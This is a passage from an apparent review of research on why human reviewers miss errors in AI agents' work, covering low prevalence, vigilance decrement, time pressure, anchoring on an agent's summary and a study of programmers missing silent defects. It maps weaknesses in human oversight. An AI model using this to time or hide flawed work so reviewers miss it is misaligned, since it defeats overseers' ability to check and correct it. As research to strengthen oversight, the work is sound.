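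Without the key, the average figures correspond to a d′ of about 3.7 at all three levels of prevalence, while the criterion, c, rises from 0.6 to 1.4. This looks like a standard change of criterion, but we can't tell from the calculation whether people wanted more evidence or had got into the habit of pressing "absent", since either would reduce both catches and false alarms.

Later experiments suggest that haste explains part of the effect, mostly in simple tasks. Rich and colleagues had people search for a T among L's and say which way it pointed. People missed the rare answer more often when there were two possible answers, but not when there were four, which made it harder to answer by reflex. However, when Wolfe and colleagues penalised people for answering too quickly, miss rates stayed fairly high. Eye-tracking studies cited in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind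 wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) are harder to reconcile with hasty key presses. People often never looked at the rare targets they missed, and when they did look at a rare target, they were more likely to dismiss it as something else.

Fleck and Mitroff expected radiologists to be safe from the effect because they spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and cited a study that found no significant effect of prevalence on them. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe later compared how experts read the same mammograms in different settings. The experts missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% when cancers were common, as *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports. The settings may have differed in other ways, since people who know they are in a study may read more carefully. Still, the result makes it unlikely that slow, expert reading removes the problem. Hasty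 answers are probably a better model of how someone clicking "approve" on short requests misses problems than of how someone studying a transcript does.

### Giving up the search earlier

People can stop searching once they find a target, but if they find nothing, they have to decide when to give up. After each search that turns up nothing, they have reason to think a shorter one would have been enough. In the dual-threshold model that Caruso and colleagues describe, low prevalence can therefore change both how much evidence people want before they call an item a target and how long they search before they answer "absent".

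Response times support the idea that people give up too soon. Fleck and Mitroff found that people without the correction key answered 231 milliseconds faster in the trials leading up to a miss than in those leading up to a catch. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes a related account in which evidence builds up towards either "target" or "distractor", and low prevalence moves the starting point closer to "distractor". This might also explain the corrections, because a person who starts close to "distractor" can reach that answer before the evidence for a target has built up, and then notice the target just after pressing the key.

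Early stopping is unlikely to explain everything. By itself, it should reduce catches and false alarms in roughly the same proportion, because people see less of what could trigger either. Among people without a correction key, catches fell by about a quarter from the highest prevalence to the lowest, while the false-alarm rate fell by more than nine-tenths. A stricter criterion fits that pattern better, though the comparison rests on only about a dozen false alarms. For moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects the early-stopping explanation altogether.

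Stopping before seeing everything can be sensible. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* cites a study in which radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue on average, but that part contained 75% of the nodules. They knew where nodules tend to be. A reviewer who reads the commands in a transcript and skips the model's long explanations may do similarly well, but will miss any problem that appears only in an explanation.

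People are also poor judges of where they have looked. In an experiment by Võ and colleagues, described in the same review, people viewed a scene for three seconds and then marked where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked. A reviewer who skipped part of a log may honestly believe they checked all of it.

### When a majority vote makes things worse

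Organisations often ask several people to judge the same item and take the majority's answer, hoping that individual errors will cancel out. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on data from earlier experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and others. The students got feedback during practice but not in the main part. Before each block of images, the experimenters told them what share would be blasts.

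When 10% of the images were blasts, individual students missed 51.1% of them on average. By the formula above, a perfectly rational observer with a d′ of 2 would miss 54%, so the students' misses need not come from carelessness. Epping and colleagues then drew seven students' answers at random for each image, took the majority, and repeated this 100 times. At most levels of prevalence, the majority had fewer misses and fewer false alarms than individuals did. But when 10% of the images were blasts, it missed more of them than the average student, and when 90% were blasts, it had more false alarms.

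A vote among three people shows why. If each has the same chance p of detecting a blast, and they judge independently, the chance that at least two of them detect it is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The term p³ covers the case in which all three reviewers detect the problem, and 3p²(1 − p) covers the three ways in which exactly two do. With p = 0.489, the sum is 0.117 + 0.367, or about 0.484, so the vote lowers detection from 48.9% to 48.4%. With seven voters, detection would be about 47.6%. These losses are small because 48.9% is close to half, and the vote would help if individuals caught more than half. The losses grow quickly as individual detection falls. Three reviewers who each catch 17% of problems, like the rational reviewer at 2% prevalence, would catch only 8% by majority vote.

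Epping and colleagues attribute the failure to shared biases, which make people's errors less independent. Shared bias did push so many students below 50%. But the vote of three fails even when the voters are completely independent, so finding reviewers with different backgrounds won't fix a majority vote if each of them still misses most of the problems. Real images also vary in difficulty, and a vote can improve detection of the easy ones while worsening it for the hard ones.

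The problem is the majority requirement, so having several readers can still help under a different rule. If a single report were enough to trigger a closer look, three independent people who each caught 48.9% would together catch about 87%, though their false alarms would add up too. *Errors in visual search* suggests that the benefit would be greatest for clearly visible targets, because people miss those almost at random. Someone who misses a faint target is more likely to miss it again, and the next reader may miss it too. Epping and colleagues also tested other remedies, such as asking people for a probability instead of a yes or no.

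### Watching for a long time

According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar. He built a test in which people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps and reported the rare jumps of twice the usual distance. People detected fewer jumps as the session went on, a decline known as the vigilance decrement. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* reports that the decline was clearest after 30 minutes of Mackworth's two-hour task, but that later researchers found it within five minutes in some tasks.

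*Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* reports the vigilance decrement, a decline in detection performance the longer people watch, in air traffic control, nuclear power plants and security camera monitoring. It occurs even when people can correct their answers, so hasty key presses can't fully explain it.

Researchers still disagree about why performance declines during long watching. Resource theories hold that sustained watching is hard work and uses up limited mental resources faster than people can restore them, while underload theories hold that the task is too dull to keep people's minds on it. An easier task should help a tired observer but might make a bored one perform worse. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls resource depletion the most popular account, but at best qualitative and vague. Unless researchers can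 measure the resource separately, they can describe almost any decline as depletion. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still treat the cause as unexplained after more than 75 years of study.

More recent models focus on how the observer's performance changes, which is easier to measure. Researchers vary the strength of the signal to distinguish three possibilities. An observer who has lost sensitivity has trouble with weak signals but still catches obvious ones. An observer with a stricter criterion needs a stronger signal before reporting one. An observer whose attention has lapsed misses even obvious signals because they are not taking in the display.

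McCarley and Yamani (2020), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement*, compared the first and last four minutes of a session and found more lapses, a stricter response criterion and lower sensitivity by the end. An online replication by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021), *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, found decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of a stricter criterion, but only weak evidence of lower sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, a reanalysis of data from 553 people on a different task, also emphasises criterion and lapses. *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* adds that inattentive people change how they guess.

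On this evidence, people who have watched for a long time can mostly still tell a signal from noise, but they attend less consistently and are less willing to report a signal. This reluctance may partly be the prevalence effect developing during the session, as people learn how rare signals are. The lapses in attention fit boredom well, but exhaustion could also explain them, since tired people lapse too.

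Lapses in attention limit how much a clearer display can help. Suppose a reviewer catches 84% of problems while paying attention but takes in nothing for a tenth of the session. They will catch about 76% overall, and could catch at most 90% even if every problem were unmistakable.

We know less about how far this applies to reading. In most vigilance experiments the signal appears only briefly, as it does when a person watches an agent's actions scroll past in real time. Someone reading a transcript can go back if they notice that their mind has drifted. Most of the experiments also tested fine judgements of sight or sound, and results have been less consistent when people had to judge numbers or other symbols. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of the field's first 75 years, describes many of the experiments as rather unrealistic.

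### Do rare targets make minds wander?

Dewis and colleagues suspected that when targets are rare, the long runs of displays without one bore people and their minds wander. Sixty people searched for a coloured T among L's in 1,420 displays, of which either 10% or 50% contained the T. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked them whether they had been thinking about the search or something else.

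People were less accurate when their minds had wandered. Of the statistical models compared, the one that best fitted the misses used mind wandering alone, and knowing the prevalence added little. Dewis and colleagues conclude, more cautiously than their paper's title suggests, that low prevalence causes misses partly through mind wandering and partly in other ways. The models were close in fit, and explaining away two decades of other findings would take stronger evidence. The researchers think they may have underestimated mind wandering, because the repeated questions could have pulled people's attention back to the task.

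This explanation is weaker because people in the low-prevalence group reported clearly more mind wandering only after displays that contained a target. They couldn't know which kind of display was coming, so a real difference in wandering should have appeared after both kinds. Perhaps people who found a T felt that they must have been concentrating, while those who missed it had no such reason to think so. The lack of feedback reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

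Mind wandering also made people slower to answer "absent", whereas low prevalence makes them faster. So a reviewer who rushes through sound items and one whose mind wanders may both miss the same problem, but their recorded review times would be quite different.

### Finding one problem and missing the next

Radiologists called the misses that follow a first find "satisfaction of search", on the theory that people are satisfied and stop looking. Williams and Drew note that some researchers prefer the neutral term "subsequent search misses" because that theory is in doubt.

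Adamo and colleagues discuss three explanations. People may stop searching once they have found one target. They may become biased towards things that resemble what they just found, so that a reviewer who has spotted one leaked password looks for more passwords and overlooks a deleted backup. Or the first target may keep occupying attention and working memory, leaving less for the rest of the search. The last explanation seems especially plausible for code, where a reviewer who has found a fault often has to keep it in mind while working out what else it affects.

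Signal detection theory suggests that finding a problem should often make a reviewer more suspicious. Faults in an agent's work may well share a cause, such as a misunderstood instruction, whereas a second unrelated abnormality in a single X-ray may be unlikely. Suppose problems occur in 2% of work items, but 20% of the items with one problem contain another. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who wants to make as few errors as possible, the best cut-off for reporting a problem falls from 2.95 to 1.69 after the first find. The reviewer would then miss 38% of second problems, compared with 83% of first ones.

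Reviewers have a reason to relax after finding one serious fault, because that is usually enough to send the work back. If the agent then fixes that fault and the reviewer checks only the fix, a second fault elsewhere in the code can pass without anyone having looked for it.

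## What does time pressure do to a review?

A reviewer who stops checking after the first fault may see no need to go on, or may have run out of time. Time pressure can come from a deadline for each item, a quota for the shift or a fixed date for the whole project, and each leaves the reviewer with different choices.

When each item has its own deadline, reviewers cannot save time on easy items and spend it on hard ones. If every approval request expires after 30 seconds, a reviewer has no more time to check a request to change the company's payment settings than a harmless request to list some files.

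With a quota, reviewers can divide their time as they like, but there may not be enough of it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs to review, L is the time a proper review of one output takes, and C is the reviewers' available time. Someone who has six hours and needs 12 minutes per transcript can review 30. If their manager asks for 60, they have to halve the average time or leave half the transcripts unread.

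An organisation may not notice that time pressure has made its reviews worse, because it learns only of the errors its reviewers catch. Suppose 5% of outputs contain an error, and reviewers who check 200 outputs a week catch 8 of the 10 errors. The number of outputs then doubles, and the hurried reviewers catch only 10 of the 20 errors. A manager may think the reviews have improved because reviewers now catch two more errors a week, but the number they miss has risen from 2 to 10.

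A fixed project deadline often causes little pressure at first. Reviewers may work carefully for weeks and then drop whole checks at the end. But a red team with a short testing window before a release has to choose what to drop from the start. Experiments on AI advice have mostly used deadlines for single items, so they provide less evidence about other kinds of time pressure.

### Trading accuracy for speed

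People can decide faster if they accept more errors. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* reports that it occurs in virtually all types of decisions, and even in insects.

The best-known explanation is the drift-diffusion model. A person choosing between two answers gathers noisy evidence, and a running total moves up when the evidence favours the right answer and down when it favours the wrong one. The person answers when the total reaches a boundary, which lies at a distance a above or below the starting point. The drift, v, is the average speed at which the total moves towards the right answer, and s is the amount of noise. In this notation, the formulas in *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* are:

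Error rate = 1/(1 + exp(2av/s²))

Mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av/s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. Someone in a hurry can lower the boundary and answer on less evidence. If v and s are both 1, the results are:

| Boundary (a) | Errors | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 1.93 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 |

Halving the boundary from 1 to 0.5 cuts the decision time by about 70% and more than doubles the errors.

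A quota can reward this kind of haste, even if it counts only correct decisions. Suppose opening each new item takes one unit of time. In 100 units, a reviewer with a boundary of 1 makes about 50 correct decisions and 7 wrong ones, while a reviewer with a boundary of 0.5 makes about 59 correct decisions and 22 wrong ones.

People who want to make as many correct decisions as possible should vary how long they spend on each item. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* explains that very clear items need little evidence and that studying items with no evidence is pointless, so the items in between deserve the most time. Reviewers can divide their time this way if they have a quota, but not if every item has the same short deadline.

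The model suits single quick judgements better than it suits reading a long transcript. According to *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information*, researchers typically apply it to very fast choices between two answers, although some have tried it on tasks that take several seconds. The model treats evidence as arriving continuously and at a steady average rate, but in a transcript, hundreds of lines may contain no sign of a problem that a single line makes obvious. Someone who reads a 2,000-line log in order and stops halfway can't notice a problem on line 1,500, however much evidence they wanted before approving. The model also leaves out reviewers' choices about what to open next. Even for quick judgements, it can't account for some effects of hurrying if hurrying changes only the boundary.

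### What hurried people leave out

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*) measured how much of an image people inspect before they decide. Forty-five novices searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, with either 5 or 10 seconds per image. They saw the whole image for a fifth of a second, then had to uncover it by moving a small window over it with the mouse. The people with 5 seconds were less accurate. They also uncovered less of the image before answering when the bag contained no weapon.

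In a simple model of search, a time limit mainly shortens searches that find nothing, since those take the longest. A deadline in AI oversight would therefore mostly cut short reviews in which the reviewer hasn't yet found a problem, including those where there is one further down the page.

Rieger and colleagues told participants that a late answer would count as "no weapon", so some of the misses in this experiment may have been unfinished searches. An approval system that treats a missing response as approval would also count unfinished reviews as approvals.

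Hurried people also make less use of what they have seen. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier findings that stress from time pressure narrows perception and reduces working memory. Time pressure also strengthens anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one meets, because people stop adjusting sooner. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which criminal investigators under time pressure relied more on their existing beliefs than on new information.

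An agent's own summary could easily become such an anchor because it is short, usually comes first, and may include a claim that all tests passed. A reviewer with two minutes will probably read the whole summary and then skim the log for anything that contradicts it. This is an inference from studies of other kinds of decisions, none of which gave people an agent's summary to check.

### Why a wrong verdict does more harm in a hurry

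The drift-diffusion model can also represent advice from a machine, if the advice moves the starting point towards the recommended answer. If the total starts at z instead of 0, with positive values closer to the right answer, the error rate becomes:

[exp(−2vz/s²) − exp(−2av/s²)] / [exp(2av/s²) − exp(−2av/s²)]

Suppose a verdict moves the starting point by 0.25, and v and s are again 1:

| | Errors at boundary 1 | Errors at boundary 0.5 |
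|---|---|---|
| No advice | 12% | 27% |
| Correct advice | 6% | 10% |
| Wrong advice | 21% | 54% |

The verdict influences the hurried person more because it covers half the distance to the boundary instead of a quarter. On these assumptions, time pressure makes correct advice more useful and wrong advice more harmful.

Early experiments fit this prediction. According to *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task*, Rice and Keller reported in 2009 that people complied more with a diagnostic aid under time pressure. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) then varied the time available and the aid's reliability in a simulated task in which people looked for targets from a drone. People under time pressure again depended more on the aid, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable. Rice and colleagues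 suggested that time pressure might stop people from ignoring reliable aids.

The effect of time pressure depends, however, on whether people answer before or after they see the AI's suggestion. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, had people answer spatial and counting problems themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion. Limiting the time for the first answer had different effects in different tasks, but people followed the AI less often when they had less time to reconsider. Accepting the AI's answer saves time when it comes first, but people who have already answered save time by keeping their own answer.

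### More reliance with almost the same accuracy

Swaroop and colleagues tested both orders. In their larger experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary sick aliens by working through a list of logical rules. The best medicine earned one point and an acceptable one earned half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so anyone who always followed it would average 0.70 points.

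Half of the participants saw a clock for the whole session and another that counted down 60 seconds for each puzzle and turned red at zero. They could still answer after that. Swaroop and colleagues defined overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong or second-best answers that people gave as their own.

| | Accuracy, no clock | Accuracy, clock | Seconds per puzzle, no clock | Seconds per puzzle, clock | Overreliance, no clock | Overreliance, clock |
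|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| AI's answer first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

Relying on the AI was a good response to time pressure for the people in this experiment. Time pressure lowered scores by only 0.03 points per puzzle for those who had the AI's answer from the start, compared with 0.15 for those who worked alone. People who followed the AI more often also accepted more of its correct answers, and its second-best answers still earned half a point.

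The result looks much worse for oversight. People who saw the AI's answer first repeated 59% of its flawed answers under time pressure, compared with 41% without time pressure. Accuracy doesn't show this difference because it combines the reviewer's contribution with the AI's.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 159 people, had a less clear result. Each person worked in four five-minute blocks, with the clocks alternately on and off. Overreliance on an answer that came first was 0.51 without the clocks and 0.56 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One reason was that people who had worked against the clock kept hurrying after it disappeared. If reviewers do the same, their reviews may stay rushed in a quiet week after a busy one.

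### Studies from 2025 and 2026

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) had 129 people judge whether two photographs showed the same person. The faces stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After answering, people saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and could change their answers. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

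The system's help improved accuracy at all three speeds, and most when people had seen the faces only briefly. Even with help, people were less accurate on average than the system alone, so they would have done better by accepting every verdict. But they became less accurate when the system was wrong, which suggests they were poor at correcting it.

This experiment limited how long people could look at the faces, but not how long they could think. They couldn't look again when the system disagreed with them, which may explain why they relied on it even after giving their own answer. The system also made only two errors in each block of 26 pairs, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well people catch errors at each speed. In an earlier experiment with easier photographs, Hua and colleagues found results that pointed the same way but were not statistically significant. They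 suspect that people did too well on their own to need much help.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts did the routine task of estimating the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. They had a time limit for half of the images in each round. The AI improved their performance overall and reduced the effect of the time limit. In about 7% of the assisted estimates, however, the AI's estimate was on the wrong side of a clinically important threshold, and an expert who had been on the right side when working alone moved to the wrong side too.

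Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. The experts also gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure. The finding on frequency is weak because 7% of 560 estimates is only about 39 reversals, too few to detect a moderate increase. Some experts might also have changed their estimates after two weeks even without the AI's advice.

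In the 2024 analysis of the same experts, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues studied confirmation bias, here the tendency to accept the AI's estimate more readily when it matches one's own mistake. They had expected time pressure to strengthen this bias, but it seemed to weaken it, possibly because hurried experts gave more weight to the AI whether or not it agreed with them.

Pressure from a queue is closer to that of a quota. In an experiment reported in *Algorithm Reliance* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2026), people recommended jokes to simulated customers who arrived at random during five-minute rounds. An algorithm offered suggestions, and people were more willing to use them when customers arrived quickly and when the algorithm was good. But people with the algorithm worked faster than those without it only when both conditions held. The University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies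 improve efficiency?* reports that the roughly 400 participants were reluctant to use the algorithm to make fast decisions. Adding an AI assistant to an overloaded review team may therefore do little to shorten the queue if reviewers deliberate over each suggestion.

Other studies found that people under time pressure kept working in much the same way. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues cite an experiment by Salman and colleagues in which time pressure did not significantly increase software testers' preference for tests that confirm a program works. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2009), people matching missiles to missions used the automation more often under time pressure, but their strategies did not change significantly. A non-significant result doesn't rule out an effect, especially in a small study. Still, the results are too mixed to assume that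 time pressure always makes people defer to automation.

Few of these tasks resemble reviewing an agent's work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes controlled studies of oversight for mostly using artificial verification tasks and indirect measures. A pathologist's estimate is a real professional judgement, but it requires only one look at one image. A code reviewer has to decide what to run and which files to open, so a deadline can affect many more choices.

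### What extra time cannot repair

More time helps people who know enough to disagree with the AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Rastogi and colleagues in which people given longer to decide moved further from the AI's recommendation and closer to their own knowledge. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that, in the same study, people with relevant knowledge were better at moving away from the AI's predictions.

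People who lack that knowledge may slow down without doing better. In research by Levy and colleagues on clinical notes, also described by Swaroop and colleagues, people spent extra time on items where the AI's recommendation was wrong but were still less accurate on them than on the others. They may have sensed a difficulty they could not resolve.

Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar problem among programmers checking a coding agent's work. The programmers ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Sometimes they produced useful evidence but misread it. They were about equally confident in every task, but their success at finding defects varied greatly, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had checked enough.

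In the drift-diffusion model, a reviewer whose tests are unrelated to the defect has a drift of zero. The error rate is then 50% at any boundary, and doubling the boundary only makes the decision take four times as long. The drift can be negative, because each irrelevant test that passes makes the code look sounder. With a drift of −1, the reviewer wrongly approves the code 73% of the time at a boundary of 0.5 and 88% at a boundary of 1.

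A reviewer can find the fault in the function that drops the last row of a table in seconds by comparing the number of rows before and after. If they only check that the function runs without an error message, they could try it on 50 tables and become more certain each time that it works.

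## How often do people catch errors in an AI system's finished work?

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, each of the 36 programmers used a coding agent to write six short Python functions for tasks such as billing members and building class rosters. The agent put its code straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. They could submit a function only after it passed hidden automatic checks, and the instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

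In each of two rounds, the agent produced one correct function, one that visibly failed the checks, and one that passed them despite a silent defect. Visible failures were hard to overlook because a comment explained what was wrong and nobody could continue until the checks passed. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), excluding one participant's last task, on which they did nothing.

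### Easy and hard defects

| Function | Silent defect | Defects fixed | Average time | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 8.7 min | 4.1 |
| Record class attendance | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 7.3 min | 4.1 |
| Report equipment status | Keeps a machine's first listed reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 7.9 min | 4.0 |
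| Order a waiting list | Keeps a person's first listed request, not their earliest | 5 of 11 | 6.4 min | 4.3 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 10.1 min | 3.8 |
| Bill members | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 6.1 min | 4.5 |

The billing defect was probably the easiest to catch because a refund should obviously lower a bill. Programmers could catch the defect in the class times only if they considered what happens when one class ends exactly when the next begins. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Their pilot tests had not shown how much the tasks differed in difficulty.

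Programmers might do better or worse at work than in the study. One participant put in less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes", and people may check more carefully when a mistake could cost a customer money. But two-thirds of the functions in the study had a defect, and with a more reliable agent, the prevalence effect might lead programmers to miss a larger share of defects. At work, they also often have to find a fault among thousands of lines of code instead of in a single function.

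People who rated themselves more skilled in Python fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these rates are rough. Experience with AI agents had no detectable benefit.

### Where the reviews failed

The billing function was supposed to add approved charges to a member's total, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The agent's code left out refunds too, so if a member paid $40 and got all of it back, the function returned $40 instead of zero.

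Many reasonable checks would miss this defect. A programmer could rerun the supplied example or test a cancelled charge, which is also relevant to the task, and get the right result both times. To expose the defect, they had to test a refund or read the code that handled refunds. They then had to realise that the result was wrong, correct the rule and confirm that the new version worked.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced all 71 cases through these stages. People went beyond the required automatic checks in 65 cases. They tested a risk specific to the task in 40, produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35, and recognised the defect in 30. They fixed 26 defects this way and two more by other routes. According to the paper's text, both of those fixes came from reading and editing the code by hand, but a caption attributes one to a general check.

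The 43 failures break down as follows:

| Where the review failed | Cases |
|---|---|
| The person ran only the required checks | 6 |
| They checked further, but only in general ways | 23 |
| They tested a plausible risk that was not the defect | 5 |
| They produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| They recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 cases, people never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, so reading their test results more attentively would not have helped. The five who tested the wrong risk made a real effort, so they probably did not know what else to test, or had not thought of it.

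The 23 general checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for, are harder to interpret. Some people who made them may not have known what could go wrong, and others may have known but not taken the trouble to test for it. One participant said, "I mostly copied the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases." Another noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the function ignored capital letters, wrote a test for that and saw it fail. These two participants may have differed in skill or in effort.

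The five people who produced evidence of the defect without recognising it come closest to an attentional miss, much like radiologists whose eyes settle on a nodule they don't recognise. But some of them may have misunderstood what the function was supposed to do, in which case the wrong answer would have looked right however closely they read it. The four who recognised the defect but failed to fix it lacked skill or patience rather than attention.

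Changes between the rounds suggest that attention and effort mattered more than the five misread results alone would imply. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had done. Participants then fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They went beyond the required checks about as often as before (about 91% of cases, compared with 92%), but when they had evidence of a defect, they overlooked it less often (1 of 20 cases, compared with 4 of 15).

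People don't learn much Python in a single session, so many of the extra catches probably came from participants who could have caught such defects earlier. One participant said the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Seeing the results was close to being told that there was a problem but not where, although participants had also had practice with the tasks by then. They still missed 17 of the 35 silent defects in the second round, since suspecting a defect was not enough for them to know what to test.

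### Confidence and better signs of a good check

People who missed a silent defect usually felt sure of their work. In 34 of the 43 failed cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the function met all its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. In the second round, after they had learned how their first three solutions had done, the averages had hardly changed, at 4.22 and 3.94.

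These confidence ratings are understandable, because programmers have just seen the automatic checks pass whether they fixed the defect or never found it, and in either case they know of nothing else wrong. Their ratings don't account for tests they failed to think of. An organisation will therefore learn little about which approvals to recheck by asking reviewers how sure they are.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was somewhat more useful. They rated themselves an average of 4.14 out of 5 when they caught a silent defect and 3.49 when they missed one. The sixteen people who caught one defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point higher on the one they caught. However, people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than people who gave themselves low ones. A manager could learn something from a drop in one reviewer's ratings, but not from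 comparing two reviewers' ratings.

Finding a defect may itself make people feel that they have been thorough. It also adds to the time they spend on a task, which was the clearest difference in behaviour. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the code and testing it again, so the difference does not show that people who spend twice as long will catch twice as many defects. People also caught the defect most often in the billing function, which they finished fastest on average.

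Reviewers who caught a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, probably because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Software that counts keystrokes as a sign of engagement could therefore rate the better reviewers as less engaged. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably distinguished good checks from bad ones.

### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

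In interviews before the experiment, one person recalled an AI system citing an article that did not exist, and said this "snapped me out of it". Dissanayake and colleagues looked for a similar effect in their data. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was a correct function in between.

The researchers suggest that a visible failure makes people more alert, and that a single success undoes this. They call the evidence suggestive because the 11 cases came from only six people. Two more catches would have tripled that group's rate. The groups also had partly different tasks. The difference in rates remained after an adjustment for task difficulty, but that adjustment relies on rough estimates.

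A fading effect does not fit the numbers very well either. People fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If a failure had briefly made them more alert, their catch rate should have fallen back to about 39% afterwards, not to 9%. Perhaps a correct function after a failure makes people especially trusting, but chance is at least as likely an explanation. The six people also always met the silent defect at the end of a round, when they may have been tired or keen to finish.

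Across both groups, people fixed 13 of the 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure, or 37%. The paper gives 40%. By either figure, an earlier visible failure in the round made almost no difference overall.

### Teachers and a wrong grade

The programmers had to work out for themselves what to test. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, removed that difficulty. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's five-answer exercise, graded 5 out of 10, with a list of which answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, for a fair grade of 8, and the others saw one, for a fair grade of 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI system had. Each teacher then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

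| Average distance from the fair grade | Colleague's grade | AI system's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Grade too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Grade too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers could find the error just by counting the correct answers. A teacher who kept the grade of 5 would have been 3 points from the fair grade. On average, teachers ended up between 1.4 and 1.9 points away, so about half or more of the error remained, regardless of who had supposedly made it.

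Some of them may have disagreed with the researchers about what was fair. Several commented that grades should take account of illness, learning difficulties or a child's family situation. That could explain why they were reluctant to go all the way down to 2, but it is a less convincing reason to keep a grade below 8.

The AI label had a smaller effect. Teachers left harsh grades 0.20 points further from the fair grade when they believed the grades came from an AI system. After adjusting for differences between teachers, the researchers estimated the effect at 0.30 points (plausible range 0.10 to 0.50), which they report as a 22% increase. The unadjusted increase is about 14%. They found no reliable effect for lenient grades, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

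There is only weak evidence for Megalokonomou's suggestion, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, that people take an AI system's strictness as a sign of competence. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after entering their own grade, so they may have used the ratings to justify that grade. Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers rated the AI system's ability below a colleague's in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that teachers kept its harsh grades because they saw it as more able.

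The estimates suggest that younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred most, a pattern Monash Business School emphasises. Goulas and colleagues urge caution because the ranges for some of these groups overlap.

Each teacher graded one short exercise, so the results provide little evidence about heavy workloads. The label's effect is a case of automation bias. But most of the remaining error also appeared when the grade came from a colleague, which suggests that people anchor on finished work even when a human did it.

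### The extra work of checking

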